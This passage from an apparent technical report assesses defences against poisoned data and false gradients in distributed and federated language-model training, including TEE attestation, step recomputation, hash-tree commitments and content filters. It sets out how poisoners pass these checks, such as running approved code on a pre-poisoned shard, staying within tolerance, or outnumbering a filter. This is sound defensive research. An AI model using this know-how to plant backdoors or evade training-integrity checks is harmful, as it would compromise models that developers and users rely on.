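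Concentrating the poison in one shard makes it easier to find for anyone who can read that shard. About one token in 600 would be poisoned there, compared with one in 600,000 across the whole dataset. A checker would have to know which shard to examine, or examine them all.

Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting poisoned documents into a training set than by the number they could write. A worker that contributes its own shard does not face that difficulty.

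No experiment published since the start of 2025 appears to have tested the inference by pre-training a language model with poisoned documents confined to one data-parallel worker. Federated learning comes closer, but participants there tend to train for many steps before they report an update, so the argument from equal weights does not directly apply.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in a language model whose layers were split among machines in a distributed run. Their attacker controlled only one stage in the middle of the model. It had no control over the dataset, so it could not use poisoned documents and interfered with the computation instead.

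## What attestation proves about a worker

Attestation can stop a worker from sending a false gradient, but it does not by itself expose poisoned data. It checks the software that produced the gradient, whereas robust aggregation checks the gradient's values. Attestation can therefore catch a false gradient of 0.7, which looks ordinary, as easily as one of −7. A worker with a poisoned shard runs the same software as an honest worker, so it also passes attestation.

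Commercial attestation comes from cloud computing, where customers run software on machines they don't own. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's design assumes an attacker who controls the host machine, perhaps as a malicious administrator at the cloud provider, and wants to read or change what a customer runs there. In a training run, the operator corresponds to the customer, and whoever controls the worker's machine corresponds to the administrator.

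### From measurement to keys

Suppose an operator wants to admit a worker whose machine belongs to a stranger. The operator prepares a virtual machine, a software image of a complete computer, with the operating system, the training program and their settings. The owner starts it inside a TEE, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial code and configuration. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings.
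2. The operator sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware puts the measurements and the challenge into a report and signs it.
4. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the challenge is the one the operator sent, and that the measurements match approved reference values.
5. If everything matches, the operator sends the worker the keys it needs to take part, such as the key that decrypts the model.

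The signature is hard to forge because the signing key stays in the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key that the company fuses into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. NVIDIA also generates the GPU's reference values when it builds each driver and firmware version. The operator has to supply the reference value for its own software by hashing the virtual machine it has approved.

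If the operator withholds the keys from a machine that fails the check, that machine cannot decrypt the model. To stop gradient tampering, the operator must also give machines that pass a key for authenticating gradients, and the other workers must reject any gradient that lacks this authentication. Otherwise, a machine that failed the check could still send them gradients.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Pre-training can last for months, so an operator that wants assurance about a worker's state later in the run has to send a new challenge.

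### What current hardware covers

Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE). The GPU relies on a TEE in the main processor, which runs the virtual machine and controls what reaches the GPU. Intel's service therefore handles evidence from both, verifying the processor's itself and normally forwarding the GPU's to NVIDIA. One request can cover at most eight GPUs, so a run on 16,000 GPUs would need at least 2,000 requests.

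According to NVIDIA, the GPU's measurements cover its hardware configuration, firmware, startup and runtime states, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty items in each GPU's attestation result, including whether the challenge matches, which firmware version is running and whether debugging is off. Neither list includes the training program or the training data.

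The GPU's report covers even less of the software than some technical users expect. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a modified kernel driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, and finding that the GPU's measurements still passed. Someone replied that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver, as the user concluded, and it would also have to cover the training program.

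Besides measuring software, the hardware keeps the host out of protected memory. On NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100, Gu and colleagues describe a protected region that can take up about 90 per cent of the GPU's memory. Data enter and leave this region encrypted, through a shared area whose contents the host can see but not decrypt.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this protection extends to several GPUs. For the newer Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA describes a single security domain that spans a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is in production and encrypts data on its high-speed links.

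| System | GPUs in one protected unit | Processor–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | – |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left out encryption between the eight Hopper GPUs to improve performance. In that mode, attestation also measures the four switches that connect them.

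A worker in a large run is bigger than most of these units. One of the 128-GPU workers in the Llama 3 run would fill 16 eight-GPU machines or nearly two Vera Rubin racks, and a group of 4,000 GPUs would fill about 56 racks. The operator would have to attest each unit and then check that the units belong together.

Nertney and Gilson (2026), both engineers at NVIDIA, list the secure binding of separate components among the problems the industry still has to solve, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. Without this binding, an attacker could substitute one device for another or relay messages between them. In a relay attack, a compromised machine forwards the challenge to a genuine one and presents the genuine machine's answer as its own.

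### Why a poisoner passes

A short argument explains why attestation does not expose poisoned data:

1. A valid attestation report shows that a worker ran the approved code.
2. A worker that poisons its shard runs the approved code.
3. A poisoner can therefore obtain a valid report, so attestation alone does not expose poisoned data.

In the rating model, the worker that fills its shard with tens sends −5 while running the same code as the honest workers, so the hashes match. To send −7, it would have to alter the code, which changes the hash, or alter the number after the code produces it.

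Attestation restricts a worker to gradients that permitted examples can produce. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, this restriction made it much harder to ruin an image classifier. However, the equivalence theorem shows that for some simple models, the restriction does not limit where an attacker can steer training. Attestation also offers little protection against backdoors, because correctly computed gradients from a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant one.

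### Did the approved code really run?

A valid report is only limited evidence that a worker is running the approved code. Bicakci defines the measurement as a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration. The hash does not cover a script that the virtual machine downloads after startup, and it does not change if an intruder later exploits a bug in the approved software. The operator can put the whole training program into the measured image and block all other code, but this does not rule out undiscovered bugs.

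These gaps weaken attestation against gradient tampering and do not make it any better at detecting poisoned data, so they do not change the conclusion.

### Does a poisoner run the approved code?

A worker that contributes its own shard can certainly do so. It can corrupt the examples beforehand and leave the software alone.

When the developer assigns the shard and the worker runs in a TEE, attestation can stop the worker's owner from poisoning the data by replacing examples as they enter memory. This works if the approved data loader fetches the examples from the developer over an authenticated connection. The owner cannot write to the protected memory, and a loader modified to substitute other examples would have a different hash from the approved one. But if the approved loader reads files from the owner's disk without checking them, the owner can replace the files and the approved code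 will train on them.

Attestation has no effect on poison that enters before the data reaches the worker. If a poisoned web page ends up in the developer's dataset, an attested worker will process it as prescribed.

The approved code could also include a filter that rejects suspicious examples. Attestation would then show that the worker had used the filter, which is valuable because a dishonest worker might otherwise skip it. It would not show that the filter recognises poisoned examples.

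### Measuring the data as well

A report can also cover data, although the argument depends on it covering only code. Bicakci's system for grant applications hashes both the original submission and the cleaned-up version given to the model, then links the hashes to the model's measurement and output in one signed record. A worker could similarly hash its shard inside the TEE and add the hash to its report.

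The usefulness of that hash depends on whether anyone has a reference value for it. A developer that assigned the shard can calculate the expected hash from its own copy, and even one replaced document would produce a mismatch. A contributed shard has no reference value. NVIDIA can publish reference values for its firmware because it built the firmware, but no outsider could do the same for a hospital's patient records. The hash then identifies the data without showing that they are genuine, since a shard filled with fake ratings of ten can be hashed just as a shard of genuine ratings can. A developer's own reference value has a similar weakness if the dataset was already poisoned when the developer hashed it.

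Knowing where the data came from can narrow the possibilities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that trains a diagnostic model on medical records from individual patients. A patient could upload a forged record, so the paper suggests using an oracle, which fetches the record through the hospital's website and proves that it came from there unaltered. The company could then train the model in a TEE and publish an attestation of who contributed data and how the training worked.

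Such a system would stop a patient from inventing a record, but a hospital could still supply a false one. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle cannot ensure that data are correct, but they consider a trustworthy source a good proxy for correctness in many cases. The source is a much poorer proxy when the data come from a web crawl, because it may be a page that anyone could have written.

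Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out that a poisoner can disclose its dataset and prove that it computed correctly without undermining its attack. A TEE that attests the code and hashes the shard would provide this proof, but the model would still learn from the poisoned data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues add that data poisoning also works when users hand their data to a trusted central authority that does all the training, where no outside worker can send a false gradient. Perfect attestation could at best make a distributed run as trustworthy as this central authority, which remains vulnerable to poisoned data. They argue that safe training requires data with cryptographic signatures from known providers, but warn that even signed data may be misleading, because real users have preferences and products to promote.

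### A recorder for federated learning

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors training as it happens rather than relying only on a startup check. The system is meant for places such as battlefields, where an attacker may exploit a software flaw to take over a participant's device. It is called Sentinel but is unrelated to the SENTINEL that monitors volunteers' machines.

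The training program runs outside the TEE, while a recorder inside the TEE logs its control flow, meaning the order in which it calls functions, takes branches and returns. The recorder also tracks important variables. The system makes the learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset read-only before training begins. The model's parameters, the gradients and the loss have to change during training, so the recorder logs how they change.

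At the end of each round, the TEE signs a hash of these records, the participant's update and the server's challenge for that round. The server then checks whether the program took an expected path, whether the gradients came from the prescribed calculation and whether only the optimiser changed the parameters. It excludes any update that fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 100 participants, using Raspberry Pi 5 computers to represent participants' devices. The participants trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, for 30 rounds. One type of attack redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and the other replaced a correct update with a false one. Each type had one version that planted a backdoor and another that degraded the model. The table gives the range of backdoor success rates across eight combinations of attack,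 dataset and division of the data.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 8–71 |
| Trimmed mean | 36–80 |
| Krum | 98–100 |
| FLTrust | 0–50 |
| Recorder with attestation | 0 |

FLTrust is a robust rule that compares each update with one the server computes from its own trusted data. Krum's poor result may be partly due to the attacks, which were adapted from earlier attacks on Krum.

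The recorder did well whether or not the participants had similar data, because its checks do not compare updates with each other. This is its main advantage over robust aggregation.

Zhang and colleagues report that their system achieved the highest accuracy against attacks that degraded the model, but their figures support this in only five of the eight settings. Krum had the highest accuracy in two of the other three, with 88.5 and 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Those two figures may be errors, since no other defence exceeded 70 per cent on that dataset.

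To measure the overhead, they trained small image and text models on the Raspberry Pi in batches of up to 256 examples. Recording increased the running time by about 9 to 20 per cent and memory use by less than 1 per cent. The server needed only a few milliseconds to verify each record. The results are encouraging for small devices, but they do not show the overhead of recording a large language model's training on thousands of GPUs.

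Zhang and colleagues claim that the system mitigates data poisoning as well as false updates, but none of their tests supports this for data that were already bad when the program loaded them. They call one type of attack "data-only", but in software security this term means changing a program's variables without redirecting its control flow. In their tests, the changed variable was the model update, so the attack was a form of gradient tampering.

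Suppose an intruder corrupts the files on a participant's device before training. The program loads them and makes them read-only, which protects the poisoned data from further change. Attestation passes because the control flow is normal and every gradient is computed correctly from the loaded examples. The server has no copy of the participant's private data to compare the examples with, so it accepts the update. Attestation does protect against an intruder who changes the dataset after the program has loaded it, which is a real but narrow form of data poisoning.

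### What it takes to stop gradient tampering

Attestation alone does not guarantee that the other workers receive the right gradient. The gradient has to leave the TEE, and someone who controls the network could alter it on the way.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that someone can introduce silent errors by changing encrypted traffic, even without being able to read it. The traffic between processor and GPU therefore carries an authentication tag, a value that only the holders of a shared key can compute. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Both ends also count the messages, so an attacker cannot resend an old one. The links between workers need equivalent protection. An operator can also attest the network cards against reference measurements, which NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference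 Measurement Sharing* describes. However, approved firmware on a card does not authenticate the gradients that pass through it.

Ring all-reduce makes this requirement stricter, because a corrupt machine could falsify the running total it passes on, which includes other workers' contributions. An authentication tag would show its neighbour only that the total came from that machine. The operator therefore needs to attest every machine in the ring, and the approved code has to include the software that adds the contributions.

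The approved code also has to be correct, because a hash shows only that a worker has the approved version, mistakes included. Gu and colleagues similarly note that a manufacturer's valid signature on GPU firmware does not show that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities. The measurement must also cover the program's settings. If the owner of a machine can choose a factor by which the program multiplies the loss, the owner can turn a gradient of 1.0 into −7 without changing the program. Attestation also does not stop an insider who gets a harmful change approved, because the new reference value will match the sabotaged code.

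The owner can still switch the machine off or cut its connection. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model leaves out such disruption because a host always controls its own resources. The operator loses that worker's contribution, but the owner cannot put a false gradient in its place.

Finally, the operator has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret and build chips that enforce the isolation. Manufacturers generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their guarantees, which is a greater concern when a stranger has the machine at home than when it is in the operator's own data centre. A defective chip can also pass attestation and then produce wrong numbers, because the report covers the chip's identity and configuration, not the results of its arithmetic. Detecting such an error requires checking the results, for instance by repeating some of the worker's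 steps on another machine.

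## Recomputing a worker's steps and recording its data

Repeating a training step on another machine can expose a false gradient even if the gradient looks ordinary. This works whether the worker cheated or its chip malfunctioned, and the worker's machine does not need a TEE. But it exposes poisoned examples only if the worker trained on data other than what it declared.

### Repeating a step

A recomputation check has four stages:

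1. The worker commits to the parameters it started from, the batch it used and the gradient it sent. It does so by handing over a hash of each, so it cannot change them later without detection.
2. The verifier chooses at random which steps to check.
3. For each chosen step, the worker supplies the parameters, the batch and the gradient themselves, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
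4. The verifier carries out the prescribed computation and compares its result with the worker's gradient. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it flags the step.

In the rating example, the parameter is 5.0 and the fourth worker's ratings average 4.0, so the verifier computes a gradient of 1.0. It flags a reported gradient of −7 or 0.7. Robust aggregation could not distinguish 0.7 from an honest gradient.

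The worker must commit to its results before the verifier chooses which steps to check. Otherwise, it could compute honestly on only those steps. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier makes a secret random choice after each gradient arrives. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the whole run before the parts to check are selected.

The commitment must also cover the gradient that the worker actually sent. A central server can compare the commitment with the gradient it received, but in ring all-reduce a corrupt worker could commit to the correct gradient and add a different one to the running total. The systems in this section all treat the trainer as a single party, so their designers did not have to solve this problem, but an operator that wanted to check individual workers would have to.

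### How much a sample catches

If the verifier checks each step independently with probability p, a worker that falsifies k steps escapes with probability

(1 − p)^k

and the verifier catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the chance of catching the worker at least once.

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 50 false steps | 250 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
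| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 91.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a worker swapped one poisoned document into each of 250 steps. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. Checking 1 per cent of the worker's steps would catch the worker about 92 per cent of the time, provided that one swapped document changes the gradient by more than the tolerance.

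The operator doesn't know in advance which worker is corrupt, so it has to check all of them. Repeating 1 per cent of each worker's steps adds about 1 per cent to the run's computation. With 128 workers, that is roughly the capacity of 1.3 workers, which seems acceptable.

Sampling is much worse at catching rare events. A verifier checking 1 per cent of steps would have about a 94 per cent chance of missing all six of the silent hardware faults that Meta counted. Checking long stretches of training instead of single steps creates a related problem, because the same false steps fall into fewer stretches, which makes k smaller.

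Su and colleagues compensate with a financial penalty. Their system is for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider loses a deposit if a check fails. In their example, checking 5 per cent of the run in stretches of 2,000 steps requires a deposit of about $493 to make cheating unprofitable. The penalty might deter a provider that wants to save on computing costs, but it would hardly deter an intruder, who wouldn't lose the deposit.

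### Why honest machines disagree

The verifier cannot simply require identical numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. Ge and colleagues note that processors also combine operations differently and round at different points, so a verifier that required an exact match would reject every honest run in their system.

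Su and colleagues measured how much honest results differ by running the same training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and set the verifier's tolerance at three times those differences. The verifier compares the whole distribution of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall distance can hide a change that affects only a few parameters. Another approach is to record the rounding decisions during training and force the verifier to reproduce them, but Su and colleagues calculate that an earlier system of this kind would need more than 1,100 times as much storage as theirs.

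Before it was tripled, this tolerance wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. The tripled tolerance wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent, and that highest rate occurred when it was reused on a different dataset. Even a rate of 0.43 per cent would mean about four false alarms in every 1,000 checks of honest steps, so an operator should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

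A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes without being caught. If the tolerance in the rating example is 0.01, a corrupt worker can report 0.99 instead of 1.0 at every step and never fail a check. Each report lowers the average of the four gradients by 0.0025, but the errors are all in the same direction and add up.

Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate attack. Their verifier keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. In their tests, differences from honest workers were usually tiny, but on rare steps they were at least ten times larger. The verifier therefore repeats suspicious steps at higher precision before deciding whether to accept them, and it limits how often it accepts them.

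With these limits, an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a certain total deviation over a run without being stopped. Depending on the type of model, that total is equivalent to about three to ten completely false steps. This guarantee covers the size of the deviation, and Ge and colleagues stress that it does not determine how a deviation of that size would affect the model.

How well these checks work also depends on the number format. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when checking a trained model's answers, rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, were large enough to conceal harmful changes. A 32-bit format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Checks on training were less sensitive to the format, because even in bfloat16 a successful attack required parameter changes orders of magnitude larger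 than the rounding errors.

### From Proof-of-Learning to cheaper checks

Researchers have worked on such checks for neural networks since at least 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning. As Su and colleagues describe it, the trainer records its settings, the order of the data and intermediate copies of the model. A verifier replays selected updates and measures how far its resulting parameters are from the trainer's.

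That distance test can be too permissive. Su and colleagues rebuilt it and tried an attack that changes a model's answers to chosen inputs while staying within the tolerance. When the verifier replayed single steps, the attack never succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, but succeeded 60 per cent of the time on an image classifier. When the verifier replayed 2,000 steps at a time, the attack succeeded every time on both models.

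Longer replays accumulate more rounding error, even when the worker is honest, so they need a wider tolerance. Comparing gradients instead of parameters stopped the attack at every replay length. Su and colleagues explain that clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the parameters. Comparing gradients also suits data-parallel training, where workers already send gradients. Su and colleagues tested only the distance measure, not a complete Proof-of-Learning system.

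In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to avoid most of the replaying. Their method, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, relies on a language model temporarily doing better on examples it has just seen. If the model shows this improvement on the declared data at the right time, it probably trained on that data.

Evidence that a model was trained on the declared data does not rule out training on other data as well. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the memorisation check could not reliably detect added examples, and Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, report that it fails to detect backdoor attacks. When Su and colleagues tested a version of the check on Qwen3-4B, their attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the check.

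Seddik and colleagues returned to recomputation but reduced the computation each check needs. In their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, an auditor checks a step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The auditor runs the whole model forward on the declared batch but works backwards through only the last few layers, where the backward calculation starts. If the resulting parameters differ too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the update before training continues. The method assumes that the trainer and auditor have identical hardware, and it cannot catch a gradient that is false only in the earlier layers.

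All these methods give the verifier access to the model, the data or both, which the owners may want to keep secret. Two systems from 2026 solve this by putting the verifier inside a TEE in an ordinary processor, while GPUs outside the TEE do the training.

Jin and colleagues designed their method for companies that fine-tune a provider's secret model. A large model does not fit in the trusted execution environment (TEE), so they divide the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The provider records hashes of the values that pass between blocks. The customer later chooses blocks at random, and the TEE recomputes them without revealing the model.

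In Ge and colleagues' system, the TEE keeps the official copy of the model and applies every update itself, while the GPU supplies the gradients. The system is meant to certify differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data has much influence on the model. The TEE rechecks a random tenth of the steps in the background and certifies the model only after every check has passed. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken eight to nine times as long.

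| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Seddik and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Each check takes as little as a third of the time of a training step |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion | 14.3% more computation when checking 5% of the run |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | Training takes 11–28% longer, and each block takes 30–122 seconds to check |
| Ge and colleagues | About 0.4 billion | Training takes 4–15% longer when checking 10% of steps |

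These overheads are not directly comparable. Su and colleagues, for example, measured theirs while training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. All four groups also fine-tuned their language models, so the figures are weak evidence about the overhead of checking a pre-training run on thousands of GPUs.

### What happened when the data were wrong

Seddik and colleagues ran the most direct test with poisoned data. The trainer used batches with at least 10 per cent poisoned examples but told the auditor that the batches were clean. For most of the four models, 10 per cent poisoning moved the last layer's parameters noticeably further from the auditor's result than honest training did. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the difference appeared in the last layer only at 50 per cent, but the auditor could detect smaller shares by including a few more layers. The method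 also caught trainers that secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

In each of these tests, the trainer lied about its data. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that a valid check misses the attack if, and only if, the trainer truthfully reports the data it used. If the trainer reports the poisoned batch, the auditor trains on the same batch and gets the same parameters.

Their batches also contained far more poison than one worker would realistically use for a backdoor attack in a large run. If one shard of a 1,000-worker run contained 250 poisoned documents, about one in 600 of that shard's tokens would be poisoned. A check of the last layers might not detect such a small amount.

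Comparing gradients should be more sensitive. Su and colleagues had the provider change the declared input, which for Qwen3-4B meant altering one token. The resulting gradient differences were typically about 700 times the tolerance, and the verifier caught every case it examined. It also caught providers that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients or secretly computed at lower precision. Again, the verifier had the original input to compare against, and the declared dataset was not poisoned in any of the tests.

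Jin and colleagues calculated how often their system would detect poisoning but did not run the attack. They based the calculation on an earlier backdoor experiment, whose 1,401 poisoned examples would spread over at least 22 blocks of steps. Checking 10 per cent of the blocks that take in data would catch the provider about 90 per cent of the time. Checking 10 per cent of all blocks would give about the same chance of detection but require several times as many checks, because most blocks handle later layers and never receive the data directly. The calculation assumes that the provider altered the dataset after the customer had hashed it.

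Ge and colleagues did not test poisoned data. They accept that their system may miss an attacker who submits fewer than 50 false steps, because in their experiments so few steps barely improved the model's accuracy and barely increased the private information exposed. That reasoning does not apply to backdoors, which need not improve accuracy and may require only a small amount of training.

### Hash trees and training records

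A recomputation check must reliably establish which data the worker should have used, usually with a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). For example, if a shard contains four documents, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results together to get a single hash, called the root. Changing a single word in any document changes the root.

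The tree also lets a verifier check one document without reading the rest. To show that the third document belongs to the shard, the worker supplies that document, the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The verifier recalculates the root from these and compares it with the one the developer published. For a million documents, the worker needs to supply only 20 hashes. If the developer also fixes the random seed that determines the order of the data, the verifier can work out which documents belong in each batch and detect a worker that attacks by reordering genuine examples.

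*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this kind of record to the whole history of a model. Its software hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model. A TEE signs the records, which go into a log that allows additions but no changes. Each record includes hashes of earlier ones, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data.

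Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning two language models, and it lengthened training by less than 8 per cent. They did not test whether it detects poisoned data. Support for GPU attestation was still incomplete, and they left distributed training to future work. The system would reveal a change to a dataset between two stages, as long as the log contained the correct hash of the original.

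Liu and Sharma record training in much more detail. At every update, their software stores fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after the update. It also repeats a randomly chosen 1 per cent of updates to confirm that the trainer followed the declared procedure. A verifier can then check whether the model trained on a particular passage. Because the record is supposed to include every update, the verifier can also establish that the model did not train on a passage, which helps show that test questions were not in the training data.

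Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 1.19 times as long as without it. They secretly added, removed and replaced sequences of text, and the system almost always detected these changes when they were made at rates that earlier research associates with effective poisoning. They did not train a backdoor into any of the models. The recording software also runs on the trainer's own machine, protected mainly by code that is deliberately hard to read or alter. They describe its resistance to tampering as an engineering assumption, and it is probably a weaker basis for trust than a TEE.

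Such a record could help after an attack. If someone discovers months later that a web page was poisoned, the developer can check whether the model trained on it and at which updates, then return to a copy of the model saved before the first of those updates. But someone has to identify the poisoned page first. The fingerprints match exact sequences of tokens, so a search would miss a completely reworded version of the page.

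### When a data commitment exposes poison

Whether a commitment exposes poisoned data depends on when the data was poisoned and who made the commitment. In the rating example, genuine ratings average 4.0 and give a gradient of 1.0, while a shard in which every rating is 10 gives a gradient of −5.

| Case | What the commitment covers | Worker's gradient | Verifier's gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
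| Worker swaps examples after the developer commits | Genuine ratings | −5 | 1.0 | Exposed |
| Poison enters before the developer commits | Tens | −5 | −5 | Passes |
| Worker contributes and commits to its own poisoned shard | Tens | −5 | −5 | Passes |

A worker may train on different data after the developer has assigned its shard and published the shard's root. If the worker gives the verifier the ratings it actually used, their hashes will not match the root. If it gives the genuine ratings, the hashes will match, but recomputing the step will not reproduce the gradients it submitted. A hash check alone cannot detect a worker that keeps the genuine shard on its disk and trains on another, so the verifier must also repeat the computation or rely on attestation that the approved software loaded and used the committed data.

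If a web page was poisoned before the commitment, the root covers it like any other document, and a verifier that repeats the step gets the same gradient as the worker. Checking every step instead of 1 per cent, or using a perfect tolerance, would make no difference. The commitment also prevents a worker from removing the page without failing the check.

In federated learning, a worker may commit to data that nobody else has examined. The root then proves only that the worker has not changed its shard since committing, so a worker that poisons its data beforehand passes every recomputation check.

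A worker that commits to its whole shard before training must still choose its poison in advance, as someone planting a web page does. It cannot make new poison at every step, which the attacker in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues could do. This is a minor inconvenience for a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues also fixed their poisoned documents before training.

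## What can still stop poisoned data that passes every integrity check

No known defence reliably stops poisoned data that has passed every integrity check, but the developer may still reject its source or filter it out. Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor the data created, tests may reveal it before release, and monitoring may catch it in use. These defences depend on what the documents contain or how the model behaves, so they work the same way whichever worker processed the data.

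### Trusted sources

A developer can use only data from sources it trusts, with data commitments to stop workers from swapping the data later. Hu and colleagues recommend the milder approach of preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

A strict rule would exclude nearly all pre-training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, supplies 0.067 per cent.

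Pages on a trusted website can also contain text from untrusted visitors. Graf and colleagues looked for visitors' comments on about 182,000 archived pages and found them on 3.4 per cent. They suggest that developers remove such text or screen it separately, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. They did not test either measure.

This barrier is weakest in federated learning. The operator can choose its participants carefully, but nobody else can supply their data.

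### Content screening

Developers already filter web text, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. These filters measure quality, and poisoned text can be well written. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of a public service that feeds subtly wrong text and code to web crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 per cent of a sample of the code, but 93.6 per cent of the service's code passed an open filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub.

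Less of the service's text passed, between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent depending on the pipeline. But the filters mostly rejected it because it looked like technical documentation, and the rule responsible rejected genuine documentation even more often. When Zhang and colleagues also filtered the data from three published poisoning attacks, the poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

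The researchers recommend checking whether facts are true and programs work, or checking where the material came from. The first approach would be hard to automate, because six language models asked to find the errors agreed with the human reviewers much less than the reviewers agreed with each other. A document can also teach a model a backdoor without containing a factual error. The researchers did not test any company's private pipeline, and they did not train a model on the service's output, so its effect on models is unknown.

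Screening works better against text that looks strange, as it did against the poison in *Winter Soldier*. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training documents. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written as normal prose.

But filters can miss poisoned text that looks ordinary. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes unusually unpredictable text from fine-tuning data. It caught at most 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples when allowed to wrongly flag up to 5 per cent of the clean ones, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters which caught every example in a conventional backdoor dataset flagged fewer than 6 per cent of the examples in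 a subtler one, even with a full description of the attack. That attack needed a large share of the fine-tuning data, so the result does not show that a few hundred such documents would work in pre-training.

### Why a filter needs near-perfect recall

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If n poisoned documents reach the filter and a backdoor needs m of them to get through, the filter stops the attack only if

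recall > 1 − m/n

The table takes m as 250, which was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed | Left after 90% recall | Left after 98.4% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above 0% | 25 | 4 |
| 2,500 | Above 90% | 250 | 40 |
| 25,000 | Above 99% | 2,500 | 400 |
| 250,000 | Above 99.9% | 25,000 | 4,000 |

A mediocre filter would therefore stop an attacker who could supply only the minimum number of poisoned documents. But an attacker can make up for filtered documents by supplying more, and a large corpus has room for them. At the average length in those experiments, 25,000 documents would be only 0.016 per cent of the largest model's training text. A worker that contributed a thousandth of that text could fit about 155,000 such documents into its shard, and the filter would have to catch more than 99.8 per cent of them to stop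 the attack.

Filtering works better against an attacker who wants to lower the model's general quality. That damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so a filter that catches 90 per cent of the poisoned examples prevents most of it.

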